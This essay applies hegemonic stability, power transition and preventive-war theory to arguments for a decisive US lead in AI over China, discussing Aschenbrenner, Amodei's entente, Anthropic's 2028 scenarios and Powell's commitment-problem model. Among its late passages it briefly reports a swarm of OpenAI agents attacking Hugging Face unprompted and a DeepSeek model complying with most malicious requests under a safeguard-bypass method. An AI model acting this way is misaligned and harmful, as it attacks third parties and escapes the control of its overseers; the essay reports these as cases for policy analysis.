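# Hegemonic stability and power transition assumptions in scenarios of a US-led AI lead

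## Two theories of how a leading state keeps order

Hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory are two accounts in international relations of what happens when one state is much stronger than the others. According to hegemonic stability theory, international order and shared rules are most likely when one state is dominant and willing to supply or enforce them. According to power transition theory, major war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state nears or overtakes the dominant one, and least likely when the gap is wide. Scholars developed both theories with resources such as gold reserves and steel output in mind. The theories bear on artificial intelligence because, in many scenarios where advanced AI turns out well, the United States and its allies get far enough ahead of China to set safety rules, and other countries go along with them. The question is whether such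 a lead would bring order or conflict.

The "lead" is how far the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese models, usually measured in months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superiority that lets its holder get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. Superintelligence is supposed to provide this advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that some writers think whoever reaches superintelligence first, state or not, could take over the world. The paper objects that at most one party could win such a race and that nothing guarantees it would be the United States. Even if an American win were certain, it would still be unclear how China would behave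 while losing and what Washington would do with its advantage.

### Hegemonic stability theory

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump that started in 1929 was so deep and long because no country was doing what a world economy needs one to do: keep its market open to goods that have lost their other buyers, go on lending abroad when private lenders stop, and provide cash in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but no longer had the means, and the United States, which did, chose not to take over.

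That diagnosis contains the theory's two conditions, which are that the leading state must be able and willing to keep order. Between the wars, Britain was unable and the United States was unwilling, so neither kept order.

Hegemonic stability theory relies on one large state, rather than several middling ones sharing the work, because international order is a public good, a benefit that others enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose that keeping the system running costs 10 and is worth 100 to the world, with the gains spread according to the size of each economy. A country with a twentieth of the world economy gains 5, so it will not pay the whole bill and would much rather somebody else did. A country with two fifths of the world economy gains 40, so it comes out ahead even if it pays for everything. A very large state can therefore have a selfish reason to do something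 that looks generous. It can also fail to act on that reason, as the United States did in 1929, so the theory has to treat willingness as a condition separate from size.

Robert Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, set out a harsher version of the idea in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a state becomes dominant through a great war and then writes rules that serve its interests. Other states comply partly because they benefit and partly because they have seen who won. The order lasts until the balance of power shifts. Staying dominant becomes more expensive, other states grow faster, and one of them eventually decides it would gain more than it would lose by trying to change the system. P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies* groups Gilpin with the power transition writers because he sees war as the way the system corrects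 a mismatch between who made the rules and who now has the power. His work fits both theories, which are more closely related than their separate names suggest.

Robert Keohane introduced the name "hegemonic stability" in a 1980 article, then published the best-known argument against the theory in *After Hegemony* (1984). The book held that a dominant state may help to get rules started, but that cooperation can continue after its dominance ends, because institutions let governments deal with each other repeatedly and check who is cheating.

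Kindleberger and Gilpin have different kinds of leader in mind, a difference Duncan Snidal emphasized in his 1985 critique of the theory. The benevolent leader pays for the public good and lets other states free-ride. Small states do very well under this arrangement and have no reason to resist. The coercive leader makes the others pay, and it can punish those who refuse and tilt the rules in its own favor. Some states may be worse off under such an order than without it, but they comply because resisting would leave them even worse off. The coercive version therefore depends less on the leader's generosity and far more on its power to enforce, and it also breeds resentment among states.

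Benevolent and coercive leadership are easy to confuse in discussions of AI, since "the United States sets safety rules" can describe either. A government that slowed down its own companies, paid for safety research and gave the results away would be a benevolent leader. One that cut off its rivals' supply of chips and told them to stop training large models would be a coercive leader. The coercive policy might still provide a public good. If it prevents an accident in which people lose control of a powerful AI system, people in China benefit as much as Americans do. But it also locks China into second place, which is not a public good. Chinese leaders would have to weigh these two effects against each other, and there is no reason to expect them to reach the same judgment as American leaders.

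### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in a textbook, *World Politics* (1958), and then tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They picture the world as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it, and many middle-sized and small countries below those. The dominant state and its allies made the rules, which favor them. According to *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023), the theory holds that the order lasts as long as the dominant state and its satisfied supporters hold most of the power in the system. Many weak states dislike the arrangement but lack the power to change it.

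Trouble starts when a strong state dislikes the existing order. Countries grow at different speeds, and Organski and Kugler focus on the difference in growth between the top two. When the second state reaches parity, meaning rough equality of power with the first, it has a realistic chance of winning a war over the international rules. Whether it wants such a war depends on whether it is a dissatisfied challenger, a rising state that wants to change those rules. In *Beyond Peace and War* (2015), Carsten Rauch describes growth in power as the source of the opportunity and dissatisfaction as the source of the willingness to use it.

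Popular versions of power transition theory tend to omit the condition that the rising state must be dissatisfied with the existing order, and Rauch complains about this at some length. The standard example of a peaceful transition is the United States, which overtook Britain without a war between them, and the usual explanation is that Americans were broadly content with the order Britain had built. Rauch doubts the example. He thinks the United States of the late nineteenth century was strong enough to take over but had no great wish to run the world, so he adds a variable for that wish, which he calls "will to power." Each of his three variables can be present or absent, and only one of the eight combinations is a power transition war in his scheme.

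Parity usually means that the challenger has 80 percent of the dominant state's power. Plithides and Tsai (2022), in the working paper *Testing Power Transition Theory Using Time Series Trends*, trace this figure to page 44 of *The War Ledger* and to a later book in the same tradition, Ronald Tammen and colleagues' *Power Transitions* (2000). Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product. The figure is a little less precise than it looks, because whether a state has reached it depends heavily on how power is measured. Plithides and Tsai average two versions of Chinese GDP, one at market exchange rates and one adjusted for prices, and on that average China crossed the 80 percent threshold in 2017. Steinback and Childs point out that the main alternative to GDP, an index built from military spending, troop numbers, energy use, iron and steel output and population, sometimes indicates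 a challenge when the rising state's GDP is still below the threshold.

None of these measures includes the quality of a country's AI models. If China were a year behind in AI but at parity in GDP, the theory would already class the situation as dangerous. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint, proposes treating AI as a technology that acts on the theory's inputs to state power, which are a country's population, its economy and the capacity of its government. If that is right, a US lead in AI matters only to the extent that it turns into output, weapons or administrative reach. Whether and how quickly that would happen is a question of economics and engineering that the theory cannot answer.

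Accounts of power transition theory differ on who attacks first and when. Organski and Kugler expect the challenger, the weaker of the two, to start the war. Organski originally thought it would strike before it had caught up, but the data in *The War Ledger* pointed to the period after it had overtaken the leader. In Rauch's account of the theory, no challenger attacks before it reaches parity, since rising powers are not suicidal. Steinback and Childs allow that the declining leader may strike first. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) reviewed four decades of this work. They found it healthy on the whole but degenerating in its treatment of the timing of wars, who starts them and the mechanism that is supposed to cause them.

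A challenger that gains ground every year has a strong motive to wait, because it will be stronger next year, whereas a state that is losing ground has a reason to hurry.

Power transition writers have also generally assumed that the dominant state is satisfied by definition, since it made the rules, but this assumption fits AI badly. Rauch thinks it is a mistake because interests change over a long period of dominance and because the United States has broken the rules of its own order many times. The problem is clearer in scenarios where the United States uses an AI lead to decide who may train advanced models. It would then be changing the international rules while it was the dominant state, and a China that had been fairly content with the old rules might be thoroughly dissatisfied with the new ones.

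### What the theories share, and the warning that comes from elsewhere

Hegemonic stability theory mainly concerns whether any state supplies rules, while power transition theory mainly concerns whether any state starts a war. Both predict that order is more stable when one state is far ahead, since the leader has no need to fight and the others have no hope of winning.

Both theories conflict with balance-of-power theory, the older and probably more familiar view that rough equality brings peace. In that view, a state that faces an equal holds back because it cannot count on victory. A state without equals has nothing to restrain it, so the others arm themselves and combine against it. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, contrasts the two predictions: balance-of-power theory holds that parity promotes peace, while power transition theory holds that it promotes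 war. Both predictions are plausible, because states of roughly equal power might each win or lose a war. The theories disagree about whether the prospect of winning or the prospect of losing governs how states behave.

After the Soviet collapse left the United States without a peer, power transition scholars were optimistic about peace. Lemke (1997), in *The Continuation of History*, argued that pessimists had failed to see how far the prospects for major war had fallen. The publisher's summary of *Parity and War*, a collection with chapters by Organski, Kugler, Lemke and others, makes a stronger claim, that American guidance "can insure peace for the next century." Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, doubt that such dominance is common enough to support a theory. They find that no state has ever been able to order the system to suit itself for long at the expense of the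 other major powers.

In Organski's theory, a power transition occurs when the second state catches up with the first. A widening American lead in AI is the opposite case, and if that lead turns into national power, the theory implies that the danger of war goes down.

Many people who write about AI nevertheless expect a runaway American lead to be dangerous, and they sometimes borrow the language of power transitions to explain why. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats bids for AI dominance as destabilizing and cites the "Thucydides Trap," political scientist Graham Allison's phrase for the strain that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The paper uses the phrase more loosely, for any growth in one state's power that alarms its rivals. Unlike Allison's definition, this one covers a leader that pulls further ahead. The looser usage is supported by a separate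 idea, the preventive-war argument, which holds that a state that expects to lose relative power may attack now, whether it is the leader or the follower.

China today can resist American demands and do the United States serious harm, but its leaders might come to believe that in two years they will be able to do neither. Washington might promise, perhaps sincerely, to treat them well when that day comes, but nothing would hold a later American government to the promise. By then it would have the power to break it and quite possibly the incentive. Because of this commitment problem, a war or an act of sabotage now, with all its costs, may look better to Beijing than two more years of peace followed by whatever Washington decides. James Fearon and Robert Powell have turned this reasoning into formal models. It requires only that China's leaders expect to be much weaker soon and cannot get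 a guarantee, so it can apply even if they are satisfied with today's rules and not aggressive by temperament.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the argument to a race for superintelligence. It quotes a study of simulation games by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who think the state that is behind "will likely feel justified" in attacking because no prior treaty settles what happens to other states' autonomy once one country has radically transformative AI. Without that guarantee, countries outside the leader's alliance could see the deployment of such a system as a threat to their existence.

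If China were closing the gap quickly, the same reasoning would give the United States a motive to act before it lost its advantage. This motive depends on how fast relative power is shifting and against whom, not on whether the follower has reached 80 percent of the leader's strength. A follower that expects to fall from half of the leader's strength to a quarter has the same kind of reason to worry as a leader that expects to fall from first place to second.

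The width of any gap between the United States and China therefore matters, and so does whether it is changing.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap stable | Hegemonic stability theory: order, if the leader is willing to supply it. Power transition theory: peace. Preventive-war argument: little motive to attack on either side. | Hegemonic stability theory: few shared rules, since no state can supply them alone. Power transition theory: serious risk of war if the challenger is dissatisfied. Preventive-war argument: little motive, since neither side expects to lose ground. |
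| Gap changing fast | Hegemonic stability theory: order for as long as the leader stays dominant and willing. Power transition theory: peace until the follower nears parity. Preventive-war argument: danger from the side that is losing ground, which is the follower if the gap is widening and the leader if it is closing. | Hegemonic stability theory: few shared rules, unless one state breaks away. Power transition theory: greatest risk of war if a dissatisfied challenger is catching up or overtaking. Preventive-war argument: danger from whichever side expects to fall behind. |

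A balance-of-power theorist would object to the whole left-hand column, including the top cell, because they see a wide gap as a problem even when it isn't changing. The preventive-war argument is more limited, since it applies to the process of gaining an American lead but not to a settled one.

The hopeful scenarios describe that process. The United States starts somewhat ahead, on the right of the table, moves along the bottom row as the gap opens, and ends at the top left with a decisive strategic advantage. That outcome is favorable under both hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory. Both theories explain much less about how a state gets there, partly because they were built to explain slow transitions. Steinback and Childs note that GDP growth and the main ingredients of the power index can take decades of work to improve meaningfully, whereas people measure AI leads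 in months.

A narrow gap between the two states is not safe either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. When they are nearly level, there are conditions under which racing is the only stable outcome. Even if both accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin, each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. The temptation to cut corners on safety is also greatest under these conditions. The paper models racing rather than war, so it adds a danger that Organski had no reason to consider. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that one thing that might persuade China not to attack is a belief that it could still win the race. China could believe that only if the race were dangerously close.

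A decisive strategic advantage also differs from hegemony in being permanent, which makes the transition to it harder. In Gilpin's theory, every dominant state eventually declines. A country that disliked the Pax Britannica could submit, grow, and try again in fifty years, so losing was seldom final. By definition, a state with a decisive strategic advantage keeps it. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to acquire one, they could not expect a turn later, and they would lose the reason for patience that has kept many weaker states quiet.

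## The case for a decisive democratic lead

Most people who want the United States to win the AI race accept that the race is dangerous. They think a close race would be worse and that no treaty could stop one. They believe the safest course is for the United States and its allies to get so far ahead that they can be careful, and then to set terms for everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published his version four months later, and his company now argues in Washington for policies that follow from it.

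### A lead that can be spent

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the effect of a smaller gap. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition, whose technology he puts 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give an equally lopsided advantage, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI systems begin to improve AI very quickly, a process he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months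 might be enough.

That possibility is also why he has little faith in treaties. In the 1980s Washington and Moscow could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a government that cheated and built a few more would have gained little. But a government that broke an agreement not to build superintelligence by starting a secret crash program could get a few months ahead and never be overtaken. Both governments would know this, and each would fear that the other was already cheating.

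Aschenbrenner therefore relies on the lead itself for safety. During an intelligence explosion, the leading country may need to stop for six months to check whether the new systems can be trusted, or to move a large share of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it controllable. It could stop for that long and stay ahead if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had a two-month lead. Aschenbrenner describes this as the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. This is probably the best part of his argument, because it doesn't require Americans to be wiser than anyone else. They only need time to spare and the will to use it on safety instead of on getting further ahead.

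Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, Washington finally offers China and its other adversaries a deal. They accept safety norms and limits on who may have the most dangerous technology. In return, the United States guarantees that it will not interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks they would accept because they would know they had lost.

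Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear technology, backed by American military power. He says no other path has been shown to work. The precedent is looser than he suggests, since the Soviet Union, by then a long-standing nuclear rival of the United States, helped write the non-proliferation treaty. The two strongest states imposed that bargain mainly on weaker countries, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the strongest state to reach one with the second strongest.

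### The entente

In the section of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) on peace and government, Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy on its own, and some reason to fear the opposite, since it makes surveillance and propaganda easier. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

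The coalition would then have military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot. It would offer that share to more and more countries in exchange for their support, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" program of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition, taking the benefits and choosing to "not fight a superior foe." With luck, the temporary advantage would become durable. Amodei calls the result an "eternal 1991," after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no rivals left. He presents all this as his current guess and says it would be very difficult to achieve.

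The AI lead would belong to a coalition, but the United States would clearly be its senior member. The physicist Max Tegmark, who considers the strategy fundamentally flawed, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China."

Amodei and Aschenbrenner differ on what the losing side gets. Aschenbrenner offers non-interference, while Amodei hopes AI will help bring democracy to the autocracies. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI that no government could block, a version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside, and he raises the possibility that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government. Chinese leaders could stay in power under Aschenbrenner's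 terms, if they believed them, but they would see Amodei's as a slower form of regime change.

His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) partly softens this. Countries that join the coalition keep full authority over their own affairs, and Amodei would ideally have every country join. But members must renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, so China could join only if the Communist Party gave up tools it already uses to govern.

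### Two scenarios for 2028

By 2026, Anthropic had been pressing this case in Washington for some time. Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that his administration had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" for the free world. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In December 2025, an Anthropic official, Tarun Chhabra (2025), testified to the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

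Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It says the right policies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

The compute gap is much larger than that model gap. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Nvidia is only part of the American side, because Google and Amazon make their own chips too. According to another study Anthropic cites, tighter controls would leave the United States with about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector.

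Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. Anthropic acknowledges the talent of Chinese researchers but attributes the narrow gap mainly to American hardware and distillation. Chinese companies smuggle in the hardware or use it remotely in foreign data centers. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, in this case through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the US government stops both practices, Anthropic expects the compute gap to show up as a gap in models. It also expects that gap to reinforce itself, since more compute allows more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better models help to build their successors.

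In the first scenario, Washington acts, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and their lead is growing. Democracies use this "breathing room" to write the rules. American AI runs most of the world economy, while Chinese companies sell to a narrow group of autocracies. The advantage deters aggression and makes the United States a more attractive partner, so its coalition grows. The larger coalition expands the market for American AI and has more influence over norms, which strengthens the lead further. This gives Beijing reasons to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

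In the second scenario, Washington fails to stop the leaks or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because its government and industry adopt them faster. Chinese hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba build data centers across the poorer parts of the world, running second-rate models that are cheap and good enough. China gains these advantages by staying close to the United States in model quality, without ever overtaking it.

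Anthropic makes two further claims about the size of the gap. The first is that a neck-and-neck race weakens safety, because companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments become reluctant to regulate. This is plausible, but most of the evidence Anthropic gives suggests only that Chinese labs take fewer precautions than American ones, not that a closer race makes labs less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year, and a US government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. American labs have stayed more careful on these measures even with Chinese rivals only months behind them.

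The second claim is that engagement with China on safety has the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. Anthropic supports such talks and says a lead would increase American influence over Chinese safety practice, but it gives no example of a rival government that became more cooperative on safety as it fell behind. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument because it competes with the Chinese labs and says they copy its models, which is a reason to check its figures against other sources. Whether such a lead would be large or lasting is still in dispute.

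### The dominance doctrine

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control of superintelligence. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order between states. Aschenbrenner and Amodei appear mainly under the "dominance doctrine," which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

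According to the doctrine, once AI can do most AI research, even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader would then use its better AI to build weapons and industrial capacity, gaining a decisive strategic advantage that would let it shut down every other project by threat or force. The doctrine assumes that the leader can keep its own superintelligence under control.

Some believers hope to avoid force by having an American-led coalition win first and then use diplomacy to press other countries into a non-proliferation regime. Amadori and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner's deal and Amodei's entente as examples, and note that people who hold this view rarely predict that the coalition will win. Aschenbrenner calls China a formidable adversary with a clear path to competing. His deal describes what the United States should do if it wins, and he urges a great effort because it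 could lose.

The label fits Aschenbrenner better than it fits Anthropic. Anthropic uses the word "race" but cautions that it can falsely suggest a finish line. The company expects a continuing contest in which adoption and worldwide sales matter as well as model intelligence, so a country could lead on intelligence and still lose ground overall. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead largely because he fears that superintelligence could go wrong, and Amodei lists loss of control among the main risks, so both partly belong to the extinction camp.

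### From chips to rules

The argument is a chain of claims. A compute edge gives the democracies better models, and a lead in models gives them time for safety work and leverage over their rivals. That leverage, together with shared benefits, draws other countries into a coalition, whose rules eventually become everyone's. Hegemonic stability theory supports the later claims, while the claim about time depends on power transition theory's view that parity is dangerous. The step from chips to models is a forecast about engineering and export enforcement, and is independent of both theories. If the forecast is wrong, the democracies won't have the lead that the other steps depend on.

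Power transition theory also treats parity as dangerous, but Organski worried about war, whereas Aschenbrenner and Anthropic worry that two countries near parity will both rush. The model of two racing states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports this worry under some conditions. Aschenbrenner also sees a military danger, since he expects two closely matched powers to keep inventing weapons that upset deterrence. He doesn't claim to know that China is a dissatisfied challenger, though. He says he does not know the Communist Party's intentions, and he argues from its record that nobody should rely on them.

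This part of the argument does not account for competition among American companies. A lab with an American competitor three weeks behind it is still in a close race, even if the country has a long lead. In Anthropic's good scenario, several American labs share the frontier, so the 12 to 24 months would be available for safety only if those labs agreed to slow down together or the government made them.

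The argument that a lead gives leverage over rivals draws on the coercive version of hegemonic stability theory, the version closer to Gilpin's view. A country that is far ahead can threaten its rivals and withhold chips and models from them. Power transition theory also supports the argument, because a challenger with no hope of winning a war has more reason to bargain. Aschenbrenner relies on both theories when he says that China will "know they won't win."

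Amodei's growing coalition looks more like Kindleberger's benevolent leader, except that most of what it would supply is a club good rather than a public good, meaning that members can keep outsiders from enjoying it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to everyone else. Members would also share medical advances and defend one another. This addresses free-riding, since a country has to join and follow the rules to get the benefits. Countries would also lose more and more by staying outside, as Amodei intends. The coalition's growth fits Organski's theory too, because every new member adds to the power of the satisfied states.

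The final step, from a large coalition to rules that even its rivals accept, requires a leader that is both able and willing to lead. Supporters say the least about willingness. Aschenbrenner asks for "a solemn exercise of this leadership," and Amodei says his strategy would take extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick. These are hopes about how a future American government will behave. The United States was able but unwilling to lead in 1929, and even a long lead in AI would not by itself make a president give up any of it for safety.

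### Has Amodei changed his mind?

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Two years earlier he had recommended "scaling quickly" as part of the entente strategy, so it is unclear whether he still supports seeking a democratic lead.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, supports a democratic lead in AI and opposes selling any chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to China. It gives a stronger reason for that lead than its author had given before. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, whoever is ahead at the critical moment may stay ahead permanently. The essay also questions whether nuclear weapons would protect the countries left behind.

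Amodei also considered a balance of power among several countries with equally strong AI, but did not think it would be a good outcome. Such a balance might prevent conquest, but each government could still use its AI against its own people, who would have no AI to resist with. The world might also settle into blocs like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Organski and Kindleberger were concerned with order between states, whereas Amodei would consider a peaceful settlement a failure if it left AI-powered dictatorships in place.

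In the January essay, Amodei added a worry about the leader itself. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body. He wanted an absolute ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, followed by an international taboo against the worst abuses.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) goes much further, proposing that model training continue more slowly. Amodei gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments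 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

He says a coordinated slowdown could work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI." Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he still wants the democracies to stay ahead of China and accepts that this lead limits how much they can slow down. In 2024 he wanted the democracies to gain an advantage and build on it, but he now wants them to use up some of it to slow down, which turns Aschenbrenner's "cash in" proposal into a policy. Agreement among the democratic labs would also fill the gap in the argument about time by dealing with the American competitor three weeks behind.

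Amodei has also changed his timing for diplomacy. In the entente strategy, adversaries would come to terms after the coalition had isolated them. In the new essay, coordination with authoritarian governments is the third step, but he says the steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with Beijing could begin before anyone has won.

He thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead may be too short for the United States to slow down that much and stay ahead. Anthropic estimates that lead at several months today and, at its most optimistic, a year or two in 2028. With today's lead, if the United States slowed down by a year while China carried on at the same speed, China would be in front.

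If American AI labs slowed down, Chinese labs might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs so closely. Slower American progress would give them less to follow, so the United States could slow down for a year and lose much less than a year of its lead.

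*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines competition with caution. It recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. It also recommends funding technology to verify agreements between governments that distrust each other, an approach that Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties leaves little room for. President Trump rejected the call to slow down and, as Kumari reports, said that "whoever wins AI wins." He shares Amodei's belief in the lead but does not want to use it to slow down.

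### The charge of provocation

Critics say that pursuing such a lead would cause the conflict its supporters fear. The magazine *Current Affairs* objected that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Its article *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* also says that he never discusses the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called even the proposal to slow down an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony."

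Supporters of a lead answer first that China is already competing. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, and to Chinese military strategists who see AI as their way to catch up with the United States and then pass it. On this view, American restraint would not calm a rival that has its own reasons to race. Supporters also cite deterrence, because a government has strong reason not to attack an overwhelmingly stronger opponent. Amodei would add an incentive to cooperate, since a country that is welcome to join the coalition, and would be richer inside it, has something to lose by fighting.

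These answers work best once the lead exists, since an overwhelming advantage can't deter anyone before then. But the preventive-war argument is about the months or years before the lead arrives. Anthropic describes 2028 in some detail and says very little about what Beijing might do in 2026 and 2027 as it sees the gap opening. It does quote a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who, after Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April, compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the remark to show that the lead is valuable, but the remark also shows that people in China have noticed it.

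Aschenbrenner favors the lead, but he addresses the risk of preventive war more directly than most. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start. In a footnote, he explains that there will be a limited period before the leader has pulled away for good, when everyone else will have a strong incentive to disable its computing clusters. He wants Washington to offer the deal as soon as its victory becomes clear, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" by China and others to sabotage Western projects. He would also say that a tight race is worse, since it has the same incentives to strike and leaves no time for safety.

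The offer can prevent an attack only if China can still mount one, so Chinese leaders would be giving up their last chance to stop the United States in exchange for its promise not to interfere with China afterwards. Aschenbrenner doubts that any treaty on superintelligence could hold while one side stood to gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. Once China had accepted the deal, the United States would already have that advantage, and he doesn't say what would make it keep its promise.

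## The case that a bid for a decisive lead provokes conflict

Bargains like the one Aschenbrenner wants to offer China can fail even when both governments would prefer them to war. Powell (2006) formally modeled how this happens in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Several writers on AI have since reached similar conclusions about superintelligence, mostly without formal models. Some want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace.

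### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both better off than fighting. A theory of war has to explain why they don't agree on one. Powell's explanation is the commitment problem. In his model, two states share a stream of benefits, and either can fight to lock in an expected share of what survives the war.

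Call the declining state D and the rising state R, and suppose that the benefits they share are worth 1 in each period. A discount factor, d, measures how much they care about the future. If d is 0.9, each period counts for nine tenths as much as the one before it, and the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. D's current strength is p, the share it could expect to win in a war fought now. By the next period, that strength will have fallen to p′. War costs each side c. D attacks if

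p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[p′/(1 − d) + c]

The left side is what D gets by fighting now. The right side is the most R can credibly offer for peace. R can give D everything in the current period, which is worth 1. After that, R will be stronger and will never accept less than it could get by fighting. D can then count on no more than its reduced share plus c, since R would give up at most c, its cost of war, to avoid fighting.

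Suppose D and R start out equally strong, so p is 0.5, and d is 0.9. If D's strength is about to fall to 0.1, fighting is worth 5 − c to D and peace is worth at most 1.9 + 0.9c. D attacks if c is less than about 1.6, or roughly a sixth of the value of the whole stream. If D's strength is about to fall only to 0.45, R can offer D terms worth 5.05 even before counting c. D never attacks in this case, because fighting would be worth only 5 even if c were zero.

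Whether D attacks depends on how fast it declines. If its strength fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight periods, losing 0.05 each time, D would end up just as weak as in the first case but would never have a reason to attack. R could keep D content by leaving it up to 95 percent of the benefits in the first period and a little less in each later one. When the whole fall happens in one period, R would have to give D far more than one period's benefits to keep it content, and it would have to hand over the rest after becoming strong enough to refuse.

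Economic growth usually shifts power slowly enough for two governments to adjust their terms many times. An intelligence explosion might shift it too fast for that, which would put the United States and China closer to the case in which D's strength falls to 0.1 all at once.

Nuclear retaliation can deter D from attacking because it raises c. In the example, D can expect to win only 5 by fighting, and its losses in a nuclear war could easily exceed that. Powell also gives a version in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits. If both states are very patient and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, D attacks only if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half of the benefits, no shift in power is large enough to make D attack.

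The threat of retaliation also protects D next period, because R will still want to avoid a war. The c on the right side of the formula reflects this. Superintelligence might remove this protection by finding submarines or shooting down missiles. If R could fight next period at no cost to itself, that c would disappear. With p′ at 0.1, D would then attack whenever a war cost it less than 3.1, nearly twice the earlier figure. A government that expects its deterrent to fail soon has a reason to act while it still has one, so nuclear weapons do most to keep the peace when both sides expect them to keep working.

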